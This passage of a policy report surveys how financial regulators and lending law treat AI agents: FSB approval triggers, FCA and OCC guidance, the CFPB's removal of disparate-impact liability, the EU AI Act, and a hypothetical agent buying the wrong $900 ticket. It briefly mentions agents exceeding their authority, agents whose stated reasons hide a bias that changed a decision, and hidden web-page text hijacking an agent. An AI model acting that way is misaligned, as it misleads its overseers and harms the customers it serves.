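| 11 and 12 | Cyber security and outside suppliers |

The FSB's list of sound practices isn't binding. The FSB calls the list a menu and says it doesn't intend to create an international standard. Small firms may apply only the practices relevant to them. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expects the list to influence national supervisors.

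The June draft already gave agents special attention. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* quotes the draft's warning that risks from autonomous AI, including unauthorised or illegal actions, can "materialise at great speed". The draft also acknowledges that people can't watch every decision in real time. An officer reviewing 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift would have about 14 seconds for each.

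The final version relies on approval points instead. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, and should oversee riskier uses more closely. The small lender might require approval for any loan above £2,000, any interest rate below 5%, and any payment to a new supplier. But because each firm sets its own triggers, one lender could require approval for loans above £500 and another only for loans above £50,000, and both could say they had followed the advice.

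The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents don't reason like humans and "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". A manager who tells a clerk to clear all unpaid invoices might never think to forbid paying duplicates, because the clerk would probably query them, but the manager has to tell an agent explicitly not to pay them.

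These changes made the advice on agents stricter than it was in the draft. The FSB attributes this to the feedback it received, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks agents pose. Respondents included banking and insurance associations and groups such as the AI Standards Lab (FSB, 2026). The trade association GFMA (2026) praised the FSB's leadership on the subject. The risk-based triggers resemble what JPMorgan Chase proposed in its reply, though its letter may not have caused the change.

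### Authorities with rules to enforce

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out what the British regulator expects of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Including companies outside finance is sensible, because a customer's agent may come from a company that the FCA doesn't regulate.

British financial firms already have binding duties that apply to their use of AI agents. They must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and named senior managers are personally accountable for their part of the business. A bank whose agent overcharges borrowers therefore can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and from programmes in which it helps firms test AI.

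The reach of these duties is less clear when the agent belongs to the customer. The Mills Review, whose final report appeared in July 2026, made seven priority recommendations to the FCA, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) lists authorisation and accountability among the issues needing careful analysis. For instance, if an agent moves a customer's savings between banks, somebody has to decide whether its provider needs the FCA's permission to offer that service.

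In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that expressly cover AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI, rate the risk of each use and apply controls in proportion to that risk. The guidelines aren't law, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm.

American brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the securities industry's self-regulator. FINRA requires brokers to supervise their business whatever technology they use, and can fine or suspend those that don't. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned of AI agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their user meant to give. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decide where a person needs to step in. These suggestions create no new duties, but a broker that lost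 control of an agent could still be charged with poor supervision.

### American guidance on banks' models

American bank regulators left AI agents out of their main guidance on models. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011 together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks build, test and monitor statistical models, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it.

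This guidance would cover the small lender's credit score if the lender were a large national bank. It might not cover a fixed rule refusing people who moved recently, because the agencies exclude simple rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would not cover the agent that reads the files and sends the offers, even though the agent has the most freedom to do damage. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

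The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. The framework covers uses including credit decisions and payments. The OCC (2026) judges an agent's risk by what it can do, not by how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

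Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's details. A bank may record what an agent isn't meant to do, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. Controls may include managing the agent's identity and access, and monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A bank may also plan for outside agents that arrive through its ordinary channels, such as those American banks have found in customers' accounts.

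The OCC chose the word "may" deliberately because it created no enforceable standards. Even so, a bank that expects an examiner to ask about its agents has a reason to keep a list of them. Firmer guidance could follow, since the three agencies said in April that they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

### What has become of disparate impact in American lending

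The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that from 1977 the regulation described an "effects test", which made lenders liable for disparate impact.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule unchanged in April 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Regulation B now states that the act does not create disparate-impact liability.

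Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the bureau had already shifted its focus to direct evidence of intentional discrimination. That approach works best when there is evidence such as a prejudiced email from a loan officer. An AI agent may leave no such evidence, because its written reasons can omit the bias that changed a decision, as Arcuschin and colleagues showed.

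Whether the act itself covers disparate impact remains open. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The lawsuit filed in October could settle the question. In the meantime, the act protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes it down.

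Other laws still apply. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, covers disparate impact. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. A lender could therefore have to justify an unequal effect in its mortgages but not in its personal loans, or in one state but not in another.

### The arguments over disparate-impact rules

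Opponents of disparate-impact claims first point out that the statute doesn't mention unequal effects. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB notes that the Supreme Court hasn't held that every discrimination law allows such claims. The firm expects the rule to reduce banks' compliance and litigation risks.

A practical objection is that groups can differ in savings or credit history for reasons lenders didn't cause. A lender that fears a lawsuit over the resulting gap might relax its standards for one group and leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay. It might also choose a model partly for how it affects racial groups, which could expose the lender to a claim of disparate treatment. Without an agreed trade-off between accuracy and fairness, the lender can't know in advance which model is legally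 safe.

Supporters reply that the test never banned every gap in approval rates. Suppose the small lender's rule on how long applicants have lived at their address leads it to approve 90% of long-settled applicants and 70% of recent immigrants, and that the rule mainly hurts people of one national origin. The lender could keep the rule if short stays predicted missed payments and no fairer rule predicted them equally well. If a year of bank statements did, the lender would have to use those instead. Without the test, applicants rejected under a rule that doesn't predict missed payments have no claim unless someone adopted it to exclude them. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, adds that Congress, the courts and earlier regulators consistently supported the test for 50 years.

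Much of the dispute is about who should have to explain a disparity that nobody intended. Automation strengthens the case for asking the lender, which holds the data and can try alternative rules on past loans much more easily than an applicant could. But an effects test would not correct every unfair price. For example, the correction that Coots and colleagues tested for one lender's mispriced loans would count as disparate treatment.

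### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates credit software before anyone has shown that it causes harm. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud. The small lender's agent would count as high-risk if it served customers in the EU, but an agent that buys flights wouldn't.

The supplier of a high-risk system must examine its training data for possible bias and design it so that it keeps logs and a person can override or stop it. The lender must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms.

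These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. European applicants already have some protection under other laws. Data protection law restricts important decisions made by software alone, and when it allows them, people can generally ask for a human review. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied that restriction to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily. EU law also bans racial discrimination in access to services, including indirect discrimination, the rough European equivalent of disparate impact.

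### The wrong $900 ticket

Suppose Dana asks her AI agent to book a flight to Portland, Oregon, and the agent buys a non-refundable $900 ticket to Portland, Maine. The airline has done nothing wrong, since it sold what the agent ordered.

If Dana notices the same evening, she may lose nothing. US rules generally require airlines to offer either free cancellation or a free hold for 24 hours when someone books directly at least a week before departure. If she notices three days later, she could therefore lose $900, regardless of the law on AI.

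Dana would struggle to argue that she never agreed to the purchase, because nearly every American state has adopted a model law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. The law also lets people undo certain mistakes they make while dealing with another party's software, but that rule fits her case badly because her own software made the mistake.

Dana's next option depends on how the agent paid. If it used a credit card, American law limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use counts as unauthorised only if the buyer had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and Dana gave the agent her card to buy a flight. She could instead dispute the charge by arguing that she didn't accept the ticket or that it wasn't what she had agreed to. The airline would reply that it delivered the flight ordered. The airline normally bears the loss if the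 card issuer sides with Dana, and otherwise she does.

A signed record of her instructions might help. With a limit of $600, the payment network could have refused the order. With a limit of $1,000, the order might have gone through. She would then have good evidence of the agent's mistake, but no rule would make the airline pay for it.

Dana is worse off if the agent logged in to her bank account and sent a transfer. The American rules on electronic transfers can limit a customer's loss to $50 if they report the problem quickly. But those limits don't cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to, until the customer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised, so Dana would bear the full $900. If she told the bank on Thursday and the agent bought another ticket on Friday, the second transfer would count as unauthorised, and the bank would normally have to refund it.

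Lawmakers wrote these rules for access given to people, so how they apply to software isn't fully settled. They are harder to apply when hidden text on a web page hijacks the agent. A transfer is unauthorised when a criminal obtains a customer's login by fraud, but in this case the customer willingly gave the login to an agent that had not yet been hijacked, and the criminal never saw it.

Dana could also claim against the company that provides the agent. Its terms of service will probably warn that the agent makes mistakes and limit what the company pays for them. If the terms cap its liability at a year's fees and Dana pays $20 a month, she would receive $240 even if she won, leaving her $660 short. Her bank's terms may also forbid sharing a login, but they can't remove the legal limits on her liability for a transfer that really was unauthorised.

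Firms have found it harder to deny responsibility for their own software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the airline's agent had told Dana that the flight went to Oregon, her claim would have been much stronger.

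A business whose agent buys the wrong ticket has fewer protections than Dana. The limits on consumer liability for bank transfers don't cover business accounts, and if the bank followed an agreed security procedure, the business usually bears the cost of a payment its own agent sent. Insurance may not cover it either. American Banker cites a report by MIT and the insurance broker Gallagher Re which found that standard policies leave significant gaps, and that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025.

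### Recommended, required and checked

The table compares official advice with the law and with what authorities look at.

| Problem | Recommended | Required | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent takes a risky action alone | Approval triggers that each firm sets | No general American rule; EU oversight duties for credit systems from December 2027 | OCC examiners may ask national banks |
| An agent treats applicants differently because of race | Testing and monitoring in proportion to risk | Illegal in the US, the UK and the EU | The CFPB looks for direct evidence of intent |
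| A neutral rule burdens one group | A search for fairer alternatives, at some lenders | Needs justification in the UK and the EU; disputed under American credit law | The CFPB no longer looks; some American states and private plaintiffs still can |
| A customer's agent buys the wrong thing | Spending limits and approval points | Depends on how the agent paid | Card issuers and banks, when a customer complains |

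The smallest firms can fall outside several of these checks. The OCC supervises national banks, so its examiners wouldn't visit the small lender if it were an American company without a bank charter. The guidance on models is mainly for banks many times the lender's size. The lender must still obey discrimination law, but an applicant who suspects bias would have to bring a case with one refusal letter as evidence.

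At large banks, examiners can confirm that an agent stops and asks for approval. But to learn whether officers check its requests carefully, they would need to see how many errors planted as a test the officers catch.
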